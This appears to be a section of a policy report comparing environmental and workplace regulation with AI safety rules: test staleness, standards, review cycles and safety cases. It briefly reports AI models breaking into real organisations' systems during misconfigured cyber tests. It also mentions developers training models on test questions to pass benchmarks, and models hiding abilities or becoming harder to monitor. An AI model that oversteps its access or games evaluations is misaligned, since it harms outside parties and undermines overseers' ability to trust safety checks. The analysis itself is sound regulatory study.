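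The two studies can both be right because they mostly measure different things. Taylor and colleagues show that the older rules increased invention. Popp shows that this invention went mainly into making the required result cheaper to achieve. His count of patents falls slightly after 1990, so the permit market changed the direction of research without increasing its amount.

Taylor and colleagues also have some evidence on direction, so the split isn't exact. Patents for cleaning coal before burning grew quickly in the early 1970s and collapsed after the 1979 rule, which cleaned coal could no longer satisfy. Work on dry scrubbers, a cheaper kind that removes 80% to 90% of the gas, grew instead. The strict threshold moved inventors away from a weak method, but coal cleaning might have improved or been worth combining with another method, and patents for it didn't recover when the 1990 law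 made it useful again.

They also disagree with Popp about scrubber performance. By their figures, most of the improvement in removal rates and construction costs came before 1990. They track how users around the world improved the technology, while Popp examines whether US patents explain what US plants installed. The results may differ because a better scrubber can exist for years before a plant has any reason to pay for it.

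Regulation also affected the amount of invention aimed at controlling nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants. Hounshell and his co-authors found that these inventions appeared in Japan, Germany and the US only once stringent rules were in place.

### An open rule can be met without new research

When the 1990 law let plants choose how to cut emissions, many switched to low-sulphur coal. Popp cites an estimate that scrubbers produced 45% of the emission cuts in 1995 and switching fuels produced the other 55%. Railway deregulation had made it much cheaper to ship low-sulphur coal from the western states, so the cheapest way to cut emissions often involved no new pollution technology. The expected market for dry scrubbers disappeared, and companies that made scrubbers cut their research.

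The law was meant to reduce pollution cheaply, so this result isn't a failure, but it suggests that an open duty doesn't always increase research uptake. An AI developer that had to keep the risk from biological misuse below some level might develop a better safeguard, or it might block most biology questions or sell the model only to approved customers. Either restriction could be a sensible way to reduce risk and wouldn't need new research.

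Economic theory usually favours the permit market anyway. In a survey of the theory, *Dynamic incentives by environmental policy instruments*, Requate (2005) concludes that market-based instruments generally give firms stronger incentives to develop and adopt better technology when markets are competitive. Taylor and colleagues answer with an argument from the legal scholar David Driesen. When one plant cleans more and sells a permit, another plant can clean less, so the seller's incentive is stronger but the buyer's is weaker. A uniform standard gives every plant a reason to look for cheaper methods. Driesen seems right about who has an incentive to innovate, but his argument doesn't address Popp's point that nobody has an incentive to exceed a uniform standard.

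### Insulation and building codes

Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins (1995) studied the adoption of insulation in new American homes between 1979 and 1988, when states had different building codes and builders faced different energy prices and insulation costs. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins (2002) report in *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* that homes became more efficient where energy was expensive. A given percentage fall in the cost of insulation had about three times as much effect as the same percentage rise in energy prices. Building codes had no discernible effect.

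This finding may not apply to building codes in general. Many of those codes probably required less insulation than builders already used, and so couldn't have changed much. Jaffe and Stavins may also have been unable to measure how much the codes really differed between states. A stricter code can reduce energy use. Jacobsen and Kotchen's *Are Building Codes Effective at Saving Energy?* found that homes built in Gainesville, Florida, after a code change used about 4% less electricity than earlier ones.

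Building codes can also affect invention. In *Improving the Energy-Efficiency of Buildings*, Noailly (2010) compared patents for technologies such as insulation and efficient boilers in seven European countries from 1989 to 2004. Making the minimum insulation standard for walls 10% stricter raised the likelihood of further patents by about 3%. Energy prices had no significant effect, and government research spending had a small positive one.

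Prices work and codes don't in one of the American and European studies, and the reverse holds in the other. The results may differ because a builder deciding whether to add insulation isn't in the same position as a manufacturer deciding whether to develop a new kind. The manufacturer may care more about a guaranteed future market than about this year's fuel price. The places and codes also differ, so it would be rash to draw a general ranking of prices and codes from these two studies.

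Energy prices and efficiency standards affected household appliances in different ways. Jaffe and colleagues describe a study by Newell and others of models on sale in the US between 1958 and 1993. Higher energy prices led manufacturers to introduce efficient new models and drop old ones, while efficiency standards worked largely by removing the least efficient models from sale. Removing the worst products is useful if they cause most of the harm, but it doesn't by itself improve the best ones.

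### What the Porter hypothesis leaves unsettled

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict, well-designed environmental rules could spur innovation and even make firms more competitive. Economists have since split this argument, known as the Porter hypothesis, into three claims, which Lanoie and Ambec set out in *Environmental policy, innovation and performance*. The weak version is that environmental regulation stimulates some kinds of environmental innovation. The narrow version is that flexible rules do this better than prescriptive ones. The strong version is that the savings from this innovation can exceed the cost of complying.

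Only the narrow version matters here, because it alone compares rule designs. *The Innovation Effects of Environmental Policy Instruments* describes a plausible mechanism for it. Every inventor takes the commercial risk that nobody will buy the invention. If the rule names a technology, the inventor also takes the regulatory risk that officials won't accept the invention in its place.

The evidence for this argument is limited. Ambec, Cohen and colleagues (2013), in *The porter hypothesis at 20*, still found conflicting results on the hypothesis as a whole after two decades. On the narrow version, Herzer (2025), in *Environmental Policy and Environmental R&D in the Private Sector*, counts only five earlier studies, which also conflict. One of them, by Lanoie and others, found that performance standards made firms more likely to invest in environmental research, while technology standards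 and environmental taxes had no significant effect. Herzer notes that that study relied on how important managers thought each policy was, not on how strict the policy was. The study also recorded whether a firm had a research budget, but not how large it was.

Broad patent studies have a similar weakness. Taylor and colleagues criticise one well-known study that linked patents to spending on pollution control, because its industrial air pollution categories missed almost 94% of the sulphur dioxide patents they had found. This is a good reason to trust a detailed history of one technology more than an average over many, though a single history is a weak basis for generalising.

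### Which findings would hold for AI

Permit trading works because someone can measure a chimney's emissions, but no comparable measurement exists for the chance that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe.

Waiting for accidents wouldn't solve this. If no catastrophe happens in *n* model-years (one model-year is one model in use for one year), a regulator can be 95% confident only that the yearly risk per model is below about 3/*n*. To show that the risk is below one in 1,000, the regulator would need about 3,000 model-years without a catastrophe. With 30 models in use, that would take a century, and the calculation assumes that the models stay equally dangerous throughout.

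Some of the pollution findings depend on a measured outcome and some don't.

| Finding | Does it depend on measuring the outcome? | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed pass mark leads inventors to make passing cheaper | No, the regulator only has to be able to check the pass mark | Developers look for cheaper ways to pass a named test |
| A reward for each extra unit of improvement leads to better performance | Yes | This works only for harms or failures that someone can count |
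| Compulsory use creates suppliers and practical experience | No | A duty to use outside testers could support more of them and improve their methods |
| A strict threshold turns inventors away from weak methods | Partly, since people must agree on which methods are weak | This is difficult where experts disagree about an evaluation |
| A requirement below normal practice changes little | No | Writing existing company practice into law mainly affects the companies that lag behind |

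The finding about fixed pass marks also applies to AI safety tests, but the consequence is worse. A cheaper scrubber that met the 1979 rule still removed 90% of the gas, whereas an AI model can pass a named test because its developer trained it on similar questions, and be no safer in use. The research that followed China's list of risks also fits the pattern of researchers working towards a stated requirement, although no one has measured what they would have done without the list.

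Cheaper testing would still be valuable. A smaller developer can afford a biology trial that costs a tenth as much, and Jaffe and Stavins's insulation result suggests that lower upfront costs can matter a great deal for adoption.

The reward for doing better than required is harder to copy. A regulator could use a measurable proxy for risk, such as the share of attacks that get past a model's safeguards. A developer that cut this from 10% to 5% could then get faster approval or pay a lower fee. But the result of an attack test depends on how hard the testers try, unlike a sulphur dioxide reading. The same independent team would need to test every model with equal skill and effort, and change its attacks often enough that developers couldn't train against them. Even then, the number would measure how well safeguards resist those attacks, not how dangerous the model is once someone gets past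 them.

The 1979 rule covered new plants, so power companies had a reason to keep old ones running. Jaffe and colleagues cite evidence that such rules delay the retirement of plants and can make pollution worse. Similarly, an AI law that required expensive tests only for new models might keep older models with weaker safeguards in use for longer. This could happen whether or not anyone can measure the risk from the old or new models.

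### What an AI study would have to collect

Popp could do his study because the government surveyed every large power plant each year and asked the same questions. An equivalent for AI would need, for every major model:

- the evaluations and safeguards the developer used, with the date it first used each one
- the effort behind them, such as the number of attempts per task, and what they cost
- the results of a common test by outsiders, repeated on older models whenever the test changes
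- the rules that applied when the developer made its choices

It would also need a record of new methods. Patents are probably a poor guide, since AI safety researchers mostly publish papers and code, and companies keep some methods secret for security or commercial reasons. Taylor and colleagues began their search by asking the patent examiner who handled sulphur dioxide controls which categories to look in. Someone would have to build a comparable classification for safety research, and separate methods that make a test cheaper from methods that help it find more problems.

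Finding a fair comparison may be the hardest part. A promising one is within the EU's Code of Practice, which asks for state-of-the-art evaluations but only "appropriate" safeguards. If the wording matters, signatories' adoption of new evaluations should speed up more after 2025 than their adoption of new safeguards. Comparing developers just above and just below a legal threshold for computing power is less promising because the larger ones differ in many other ways. Comparing countries is also less promising, because a company that changes its testing for the EU may use the same tests for a model it sells everywhere.

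The sample would still be small. Popp had 180 scrubbers and struggled with the 26 that mattered most, while the drafters of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover five to 15 companies. Each company may release several models, but the same team usually tests them, so ten models from one developer are closer to one observation than to ten. Interviews and co-authorship records, which Taylor and colleagues used alongside their statistics, would probably be more informative at first. Researchers could collect both now, and would have to start soon to capture what developers did before the rules took hold.

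## How requirements are kept up to date

Unlike a sulphur dioxide reading, which meant the same in 1990 as in 1971, a score on an AI test can lose its meaning within about a year. This happens when models become too capable for the test, developers train on its questions, or someone finds mistakes in it. A law that names an AI test therefore needs a way to replace it, and regulators in older fields have found it hard to replace tests on time.

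### How quickly AI tests wear out

In July 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and Epoch declared the test saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026). A saturated test can no longer be used to distinguish between strong models.

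The two scores are not strictly comparable because Epoch changed the questions between them. Its corrected version of June 2026 has 43 problems, and the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A law that had named the 2025 edition would have kept the uncorrected problems in use.

Mistakes in a benchmark can matter more than saturation. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks with automatic checks on whether a model's solution works. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty checks that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 tasks make up 16% of the whole test. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. If a law had set a pass mark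 of 90%, a model that wrote its own correct solution to every task might have failed with 84%, while a model that had memorised the official solutions could have passed.

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In May 2026, METR said its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview was already at least 16 hours.

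Trials with people have no such ceiling, but they are slow. In mid-2025, Hong and colleagues tested whether AI models helped novices with biology laboratory work. Developers had released newer models by the time the results were published in February 2026, so the trial couldn't show how much a current model would help.

An outdated test can make a rule too strict or too lenient, depending on what it measures. If it measures a dangerous ability, every new model scores high, and the developer can no longer use the test to show that a model is safe. This is inconvenient, but it errs on the side of caution. If the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests, every new model also scores high, but that counts as a pass. Regulators should probably worry most about old refusal tests, since nobody in the company has a reason to complain about them.

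Occasionally a developer has to stop a test within days. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured cyber tests, and it halted external cyber evaluations that month (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If a law had required those evaluations before every release, Anthropic would have had to run tests it considered unsafe, hold back its models or break the law. A law that requires a test should therefore let an official suspend the requirement immediately.

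### A simple model of staleness

Suppose a method stays useful for *L* months after publication, takes *a* months to get into the rule, and the rule is revised every *T* months. On the day of a revision, the newest method that officials can put in the rule is already *a* months old. It has *L* − *a* useful months left and stays in the rule for *T* months. The share of the time in which the rule names a useful method is therefore at most

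(*L* − *a*) / *T*

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100%. It is "at most" because officials might choose an older method. The rule need never be stale if *a* + *T* is no greater than *L*, since *a* + *T* is the method's age just before officials replace it.

| Useful life (*L*) | Time to enter the rule (*a*) | Time between revisions (*T*) | Largest share of time with a useful method |
|---|---|---|---|
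| 14 months | 12 months | 24 months | 8% |
| 14 months | 12 months | 6 months | 33% |
| 14 months | 3 months | 24 months | 46% |
| 14 months | 3 months | 6 months | 100% |
| 14 months | 18 months | Any | 0% |
| 36 months | 12 months | 24 months | 100% |

With the first row as the baseline, cutting the time a method takes to enter the rule from 12 months to three helps more than revising the rule four times as often. If a method takes longer to enter the rule than it stays useful, revising the rule more often does not help. The last row shows that an ordinary two-year cycle is fast enough for requirements that change slowly, such as keeping records of tests or giving outside evaluators access to a model.

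The 14 months come from FrontierMath Tier 4, a mathematics test, and a safety test might stay useful for more or less time. Naming a test in law would probably shorten that time, because every developer would then have a reason to train on similar questions. Another assumption in the model is that researchers have a better test ready when the old one stops being useful.

Legislators have several ways to reduce *a* or *T*.

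| Device | What triggers a change | Who acts | How long it takes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated reference | Officials decide to write a new rule | The regulator | Months to many years | The old edition stays in force |
| Undated reference | A standards body publishes a new edition | The standards body | No extra time | The law forbids it, or the body is slow |
| Scheduled review | A date in the law | An agency, sometimes followed by the legislature | Often years | The deadline passes, or the review changes nothing |
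| Expiry date | A date in the law | Whoever must renew the rule | The rule lapses that day | Protection disappears, or officials renew the old text |
| Delegated rule-making | Officials judge that the facts have changed | An agency or the European Commission | Months to years | Nobody uses the power |
| Living guidance | Officials see a problem or a new method | The regulator's staff | Days to months | Firms ignore it, or treat it as law |

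### Dated references in US workplace rules

A dated reference to a standard fixes one edition, while an undated reference always means the latest. US workplace safety law relies on dated references. A 1970 Act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator, and gave it two years to adopt existing consensus standards without the usual public procedure. These are technical documents that committees of manufacturers, users and other experts have agreed on. OSHA adopted a great many of them, and a lot were already several years old.

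Replacing the standards that regulations cite can be slow. OSHA's *Incorporation by reference*, the regulation that lists these standards, requires the agency to publish a document in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before it can enforce any other edition. For example, OSHA's rule on flammable liquids cited the September 1951 edition of the American Petroleum Institute's standard for oil tanks with riveted shells. The institute withdrew the standard in 1974 and never replaced it, but OSHA (2005) did not remove the reference until 31 years later.

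The rule required tanks to follow "acceptable good standards of design" and listed the 1951 document as one way to comply. Builders could therefore use a better design, but they could also use one that the document's publisher had abandoned. If nobody removes an outdated deemed-to-comply method, the minimum standard stays low even when better methods are also allowed.

In November 2004 OSHA began an effort to update rules based on consensus standards, some more than 30 years old. EHS Today's *OSHA to Update Agency Standards Based on Consensus Standards* lists the procedures OSHA planned to use. Under notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposal, considers the public's responses and issues a final rule. A direct final rule skips the proposal and takes effect unless someone raises a significant objection. Technical amendments are for small corrections.

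OSHA has updated its references one subject at a time. Its list of changes includes safety signs in 2013 and eye protection in 2015 and 2016. The eye protection update took about a year from proposal to final rule, even though it mostly brought the law into line with equipment already on sale. OSHA (2019) also removed or revised outdated requirements in the fourth round of a separate clean-up programme.

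Some references to 1960s standards remain because OSHA chose to keep them. When OSHA (2013) added new standards for safety signs, it kept the 1967 and 1968 editions as an alternative so that employers wouldn't have to replace signs that still worked. This is sensible for signs, but an AI developer with the same choice could keep using a test that no longer found problems.

Slow procedures explain much of the remaining delay in updating requirements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) that OSHA took more than seven years on average to issue a significant safety or health standard between 1981 and 2010. An agency with so few staff hours for each rule will naturally address a new danger before it replaces an old citation.

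OSHA's enforcement policy reduces the damage from outdated rules by not fining employers who follow a newer consensus standard instead, provided that the newer standard clearly protects workers at least as well. This lets careful employers adopt newer standards before the rules are updated, but gives other employers no reason to do so.

### Objections to undated references

US federal agencies can't use undated references to keep their requirements current. Such references would make each new edition of a document law on the day its publisher released it, but the Office of the Federal Register approves only a specific edition, and its rules exclude later revisions.

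One objection is that an undated reference hands lawmaking to a private body. A standards committee could make a duty stricter or weaker without any elected official agreeing, and companies often employ many of its members. Another objection is that people need to be able to read the law to obey it. Standards bodies usually copyright and sell their documents, so a new edition could bind a small firm that doesn't know about it.

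The EU's Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 uses undated references. It requires manufacturers to measure tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide by three numbered standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), without specifying an edition. The test machine leaves the tiny holes in a cigarette filter open, but smokers partly cover them with their fingers and lips, so the machine can record much less of these substances than a smoker inhales.

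A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking challenged this method, but the method stayed in place after a 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that the EU could enforce the standards against manufacturers, who had access to official copies, but not against the general public, because the EU had not published them in its Official Journal.

The undated reference didn't bring in the better test either, because in 2018 ISO published the method with the holes blocked as a separate standard with its own number. An undated reference picks up new editions of the same standard, but a new method often comes from different people and has a different name. This would happen frequently in AI safety, where research groups compete to replace each other's benchmarks.

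A law should be public, but publishing an AI test, unlike publishing a crane or cigarette standard, lets developers train their models on the questions. An undated reference to a secret question bank would make both legal objections worse. A legislature could instead name a public body and require developers to submit their models to its current tests. The law would then specify who does the testing and what happens after a failure, while the questions could change every week. The public body would need enough expertise to keep its tests good, and developers would need some way to challenge a faulty one.

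### The delayed European standards for AI

The EU's use of dated references depends heavily on standards bodies. Under the presumption of conformity, a product that meets an officially referenced standard, called a harmonised standard, is treated as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who was investigating how the EU makes its AI standards. The Commission asks a European standards body for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal.

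Standards for AI have been slow to arrive. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff updated in October 2026, says the bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025.

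The first standard, EN 18286:2026, was adopted on 12 July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert, it took legal effect on 14 October, after the Commission published the reference to it. That was 41 months after the request and three months after adoption. The other standards were still in development in October.

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its work up to the required level. This is a management-based requirement, so it should go out of date slowly. It may also have been easier to finish than a standard on accuracy or security, because a committee can agree that a company needs a testing procedure without agreeing on the test.

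Late standards have delayed the law itself. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, late standards and late preparations by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit will now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a year later.

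According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the Commission wanted to tie the start of the duties to the arrival of the standards, with a final date in case they never came. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that legislators chose fixed dates instead. That seems wiser, because under the Commission's version a slow committee would have delayed the law, and companies that wanted a delay could have sat on the committee. The drawback of fixed dates is that the duties may begin before the standards are ready, leaving firms to work out compliance for themselves.

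Standards for general-purpose models are further behind. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any, and it pointed developers to the Code of Practice instead. According to the European Parliament's note, only a harmonised standard can give a presumption of conformity. If the Commission requested standards in late 2026 and the work went at the same pace, the first would take effect in spring 2030.

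If the committee wrote a specific test into such a standard, replacing it would be slow too. A revised edition gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission publishes a reference to it. Even if experts agreed on the new text immediately, a three-month wait for publication would use up more than a fifth of a 14-month useful life.

### Five-year reviews that take ten

A law can also require officials to review a rule on a fixed schedule. The US Clean Air Act required the EPA to review its national air-quality standards by the end of 1980 and every five years after that. A committee of outside scientists advises the agency, so the reviews are meant to bring new research into the standards.

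| Pollutant | Years in which the EPA set its health standard or completed a review | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | 1978, 2008, 2016 | 30 years |
| Sulphur dioxide | 1971, 1996, 2010, 2019 | 25 years |
| Carbon monoxide | 1971, 1985, 1994, 2011 | 17 years |
| Particles | 1971, 1987, 1997, 2006, 2012, 2020, 2024 | 16 years |
| Ozone | 1971, 1979, 1993, 1997, 2008, 2015, 2020 | 14 years |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1971, 1985, 1996, 2010, 2018 | 14 years |

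Of the 23 gaps that ended after 1980, 20 were longer than five years. The reviews are slow partly because the EPA has to assess a large body of health research, consult its scientists and the public, and write a decision that can survive a lawsuit from either side.

The worst case was lead. The EPA cut the permitted level by a factor of ten when it revised the standard in 2008, so the old limit had for years been far looser than the evidence justified. The agency acted under a federal court deadline, after campaigners sued over the missing review. The Clean Air Act lets citizens bring such cases, and without this right the review would probably have slipped even further.

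The review schedule for the EU Code of Practice is less binding. The European Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, which puts the first review no later than July 2027. The Office may also start an update in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the rules, and may propose a faster process. The European Union's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024), the part of the AI Act that covers such codes, only requires the Office to encourage and facilitate reviews "as appropriate", so an outsider who thought a review was overdue would have little basis for a lawsuit.

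An update also needs the companies' consent. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* noted that signatories would have to sign any new version. If an update added an expensive evaluation, some companies might sign and others might refuse, and the AI Office would have to supervise them under two versions. Article 56 also allows the Commission to approve a code and make it valid throughout the EU. That would avoid the need for consent, but the Commission would probably need a new legal act for each revision.

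The Code mostly leaves the choice of tests to developers, so reviews of the Code matter mainly for its fixed parts, such as the four main risks that every signatory must assess. If the Code specified the tests, two years between reviews would be far too long.

Developers have to review their own safety frameworks more often. Under the Code, the European Commission expects each signatory to reassess its framework every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think the framework is no longer adequate. Such grounds include serious incidents, near misses, safeguards that have become less effective, and changes in a model's abilities.

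A paper that shows how to defeat a common safeguard would fit that list, so it could trigger an early review. A paper that introduces a better evaluation fits less well, because it changes what the developer could learn without changing the risk. The developer must still keep its framework "at least state-of-the-art", but it could reasonably wait until the annual review to consider the new method. In the model, *T* is then 12 months. If the developer can adopt a new evaluation within two months of its publication, a 14-month useful life is just long enough.

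California's S.B. 53 also requires two kinds of review. Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must report every year on whether to change the law's definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer, taking account of technical developments and scientific literature. The legislature can ignore the department's recommendations. This second review concerns which companies the law covers, and officials don't have to assess whether developers' tests are still any good.

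### Expiry dates and delegated powers

An expiry date forces officials to act if they want to keep a rule, whereas OSHA could keep the tank standard by leaving it alone. Most Australian federal regulations lapse automatically after about ten years unless the government remakes them, though it can do so with hardly any changes. An expiry date also helps a rule's opponents, who only have to delay its replacement.

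A legislature could put an expiry date on the test named in a safety law while keeping the law itself in force. Ten years is too long to keep an AI test, but letting the whole law lapse every year would risk gaps in protection. Suppose a law requires state-of-the-art evaluations and accepts a particular biology test as sufficient for 12 months. If officials do nothing, the test is no longer automatically accepted after that, and developers must again justify their own choice. The duty to evaluate continues, so the officials' delay leaves no gap in protection.

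With delegated rule-making, the legislature fixes the purpose and lets an agency change the details. The AI Act, for example, lets the Commission change the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 computing operations, or add other benchmarks, as technology develops. After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this period by another three.

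Six months would be faster than OSHA's seven years, but someone has to decide to start the process. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, although developers had found many ways to get more from the same computing power. The EU's tobacco directive gives the Commission a similar power to change how manufacturers measure emissions as science develops, but the Commission had not used it to replace the disputed test by the 2022 ruling. A delegated power seems to work best with a duty to review the evidence on a fixed date and publish reasons for leaving the rule unchanged.

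New York's new office could in principle use its rule-making power under the RAISE Act to require developers to report details such as the number of attempts in each test, and update those requirements as evaluation methods improve. A court could overturn a rule that went beyond the Act, so the office could not turn reporting duties into a general safety standard.

### Living guidance

Guidance is the quickest way to update requirements because officials can publish it without changing the law. The Code's third draft proposed relying on "dynamic sources" that developers would be expected to monitor, such as incident databases, up-to-date risk registers and AI Office guidance. The final Code keeps part of this idea. Signatories must consider relevant information from the AI Office and its Scientific Panel when they identify risks, and must interpret the safety chapter in line with the Office's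 guidance on the AI Act.

A new warning from the Scientific Panel could therefore affect a developer's next risk assessment without any amendment to the Code. The public register that Eder and colleagues proposed would work similarly for evaluation methods. China's monthly question updates are a narrower version of the same approach.

Under the EU GPAI Code of Practice, developers should allocate four responsibilities for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) shows how guidance can add detail to such requirements. It interprets the four terms using EU law and practices from other safety-critical industries, and turns the result into priorities and a detailed checklist.

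This guidance covers one of the Code's ten commitments and came out 15 months after the Code was published, so even guidance can be slow. The delay probably matters little here, because the best way to divide responsibility within a company changes slowly. Guidance on how to test for deception would have to come sooner and be updated more often.

Guidance is subject to weaker public checks than a formal rule. Officials can issue it without a vote, and companies may follow it as if it were binding, as British firms did with the testing of kettles. The weaker checks matter less if each document has a review date and officials say what evidence would change their minds. A regulator could also use guidance in emergencies, for instance to tell developers it will not penalise them for suspending a dangerous test. Such guidance would have covered a halt like Anthropic's within a day.

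### Has new research changed an AI rule yet?

There seems to be no clear case yet of officials replacing a required safety method because researchers found a better one. The EU had apparently not revised its Code by late November 2026. China's drafters added an inspection for hidden backdoors while still writing their standard, but they published no reason and kept the same pass marks.

In July 2026, less than two years after the AI Act entered into force, legislators added to its list of banned practices. The amendment bans AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies from 2 December 2026.

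The recitals attribute this change to technological and social developments, including the widespread use of "nudification" apps. So visible harm to many people prompted the change, rather than a new evaluation or safeguard. Successful research on severe risks does not prompt updates in this way, because a good test reveals the danger before the public sees any harm.

Supervisors can learn of new findings before anyone amends a rule. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments and safety practices after recent incidents. It also wants information about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If the answers show that a common monitoring method has stopped working, the AI Office could tell signatories before the 2027 review that the method is no longer state of the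 art.

New research can also change what the ban on intimate images requires. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they "align with the state-of-the-art measures" and demonstrably prevent such images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Examples include cleaning the training data, teaching a model to refuse and filtering its output. A developer may therefore have to adopt a better filter once it becomes established, even if the law is not amended again.

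## Letting developers prove safety by their own methods

A regulator can ask a developer to prove that its model is safe enough and let it choose the method, instead of naming a test and replacing it every few months. Someone then has to judge the proof, and the law has to specify who must convince whom and what evidence is enough. Older industries do this with safety cases and equivalence clauses. California decided in September 2026 to try private verifiers as well.

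### What a safety case contains

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points out that safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms in 1992, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. An operator can't run a platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case.

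*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI developers should likewise be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and presents safety cases as one way to do this. A very short safety case, with invented figures, might look like this.

| Part | Example | How a critic could attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Model A gives people without laboratory training no significant help in making a dangerous pathogen | "Significant" needs a number |
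| Argument | Novices mostly fail at the laboratory work, so a model that doesn't help with that doesn't help much overall | A novice might pay someone else to do the laboratory work |
| Evidence | In a trial of a harmless stand-in task, 12 of 100 volunteers succeeded with the model and 10 of 100 without it | The trial may be too small |
| Assumptions | The stand-in is as hard as the real task, and the testers drew out everything the model can do | Someone may find a better way to draw out its abilities |

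The criticism of the evidence is valid. With 100 people in each group, the difference of 2 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of almost 9 points, so the model might have doubled the success rate. To cut the margin to 3 points, the developer would need about 835 people in each group. A regulator judging the safety case can therefore reject the trial as too small.

### How new research enters the case

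Suppose researchers publish a cheap training method that sharply raises models' biology scores. This finding is a rebuttal because it undermines the assumption that the testers drew out everything Model A can do. The developer then has to either repeat the trial with the new training method, add a safeguard and rewrite the argument around it, or withdraw the claim.

Now suppose another team publishes a reliable way to detect a model that is hiding its abilities. If the developer tries it on Model A and finds nothing, the result is new evidence for the same assumption. Officials don't have to amend a rule before either finding can count, as they would if the rule prescribed a bank of 2,000 test questions.

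Someone has to be responsible for checking whether the assumptions in a safety case still hold. A developer that files its case at release and never reopens it won't notice when one fails. The law would need to make developers update their cases when an assumption fails, and to let outsiders read enough of each case to know which assumptions to test.

Safety cases can also create demand for kinds of research that a testing rule ignores. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four kinds:

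- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe. This relies mainly on evaluations of what it can do.
- Outside controls would stop it even if it tried. This relies on red-teaming and on research into monitoring.
- It could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to. This relies on research into how models form goals, and on ways to inspect their internal workings.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. This would apply only to much more powerful systems, and people would first need good reason to trust the advisers.

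Developers will find it harder to argue that a model is safe because it can't cause serious harm, since Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick biology tests. They will have to rely more on arguments that their controls are adequate or that the model is trustworthy, and the methods for showing either are less mature. An honest safety case may fail because nobody has a good enough method yet, which would be inconvenient for the developer but would also give it a strong reason to fund the missing research.

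OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends safety cases to training, before there is a finished model to release. The break-ins during Anthropic's cyber tests show why a case that covers only release can come too late. A case for training is harder to write, though, because the developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The developer has to argue from forecasts, tests of earlier versions, and its ability to contain the model and stop the run.

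### When the case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely leaked and touched a very hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. The safety case was the best chance to find it, but the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the Ministry accepted the case anyway. QinetiQ supported it without checking the work properly.

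The same could happen with AI. A developer could produce a thousand pages about a model it has already decided to release, and officials with a few weeks to respond might check only that every heading is there. The freedom to use better methods would then achieve nothing, because nobody would be checking whether the methods worked.

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that authors would start from the dangers. He also wanted to make them shorter and easier to understand, and to involve the people who operate the aircraft more in writing them. These changes seem sensible, although a new name alone won't do much. Shortening the cases helps research uptake more directly, because an outside scientist can find a weak assumption much faster in ten pages than in a thousand.

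### Nancy Leveson's objection

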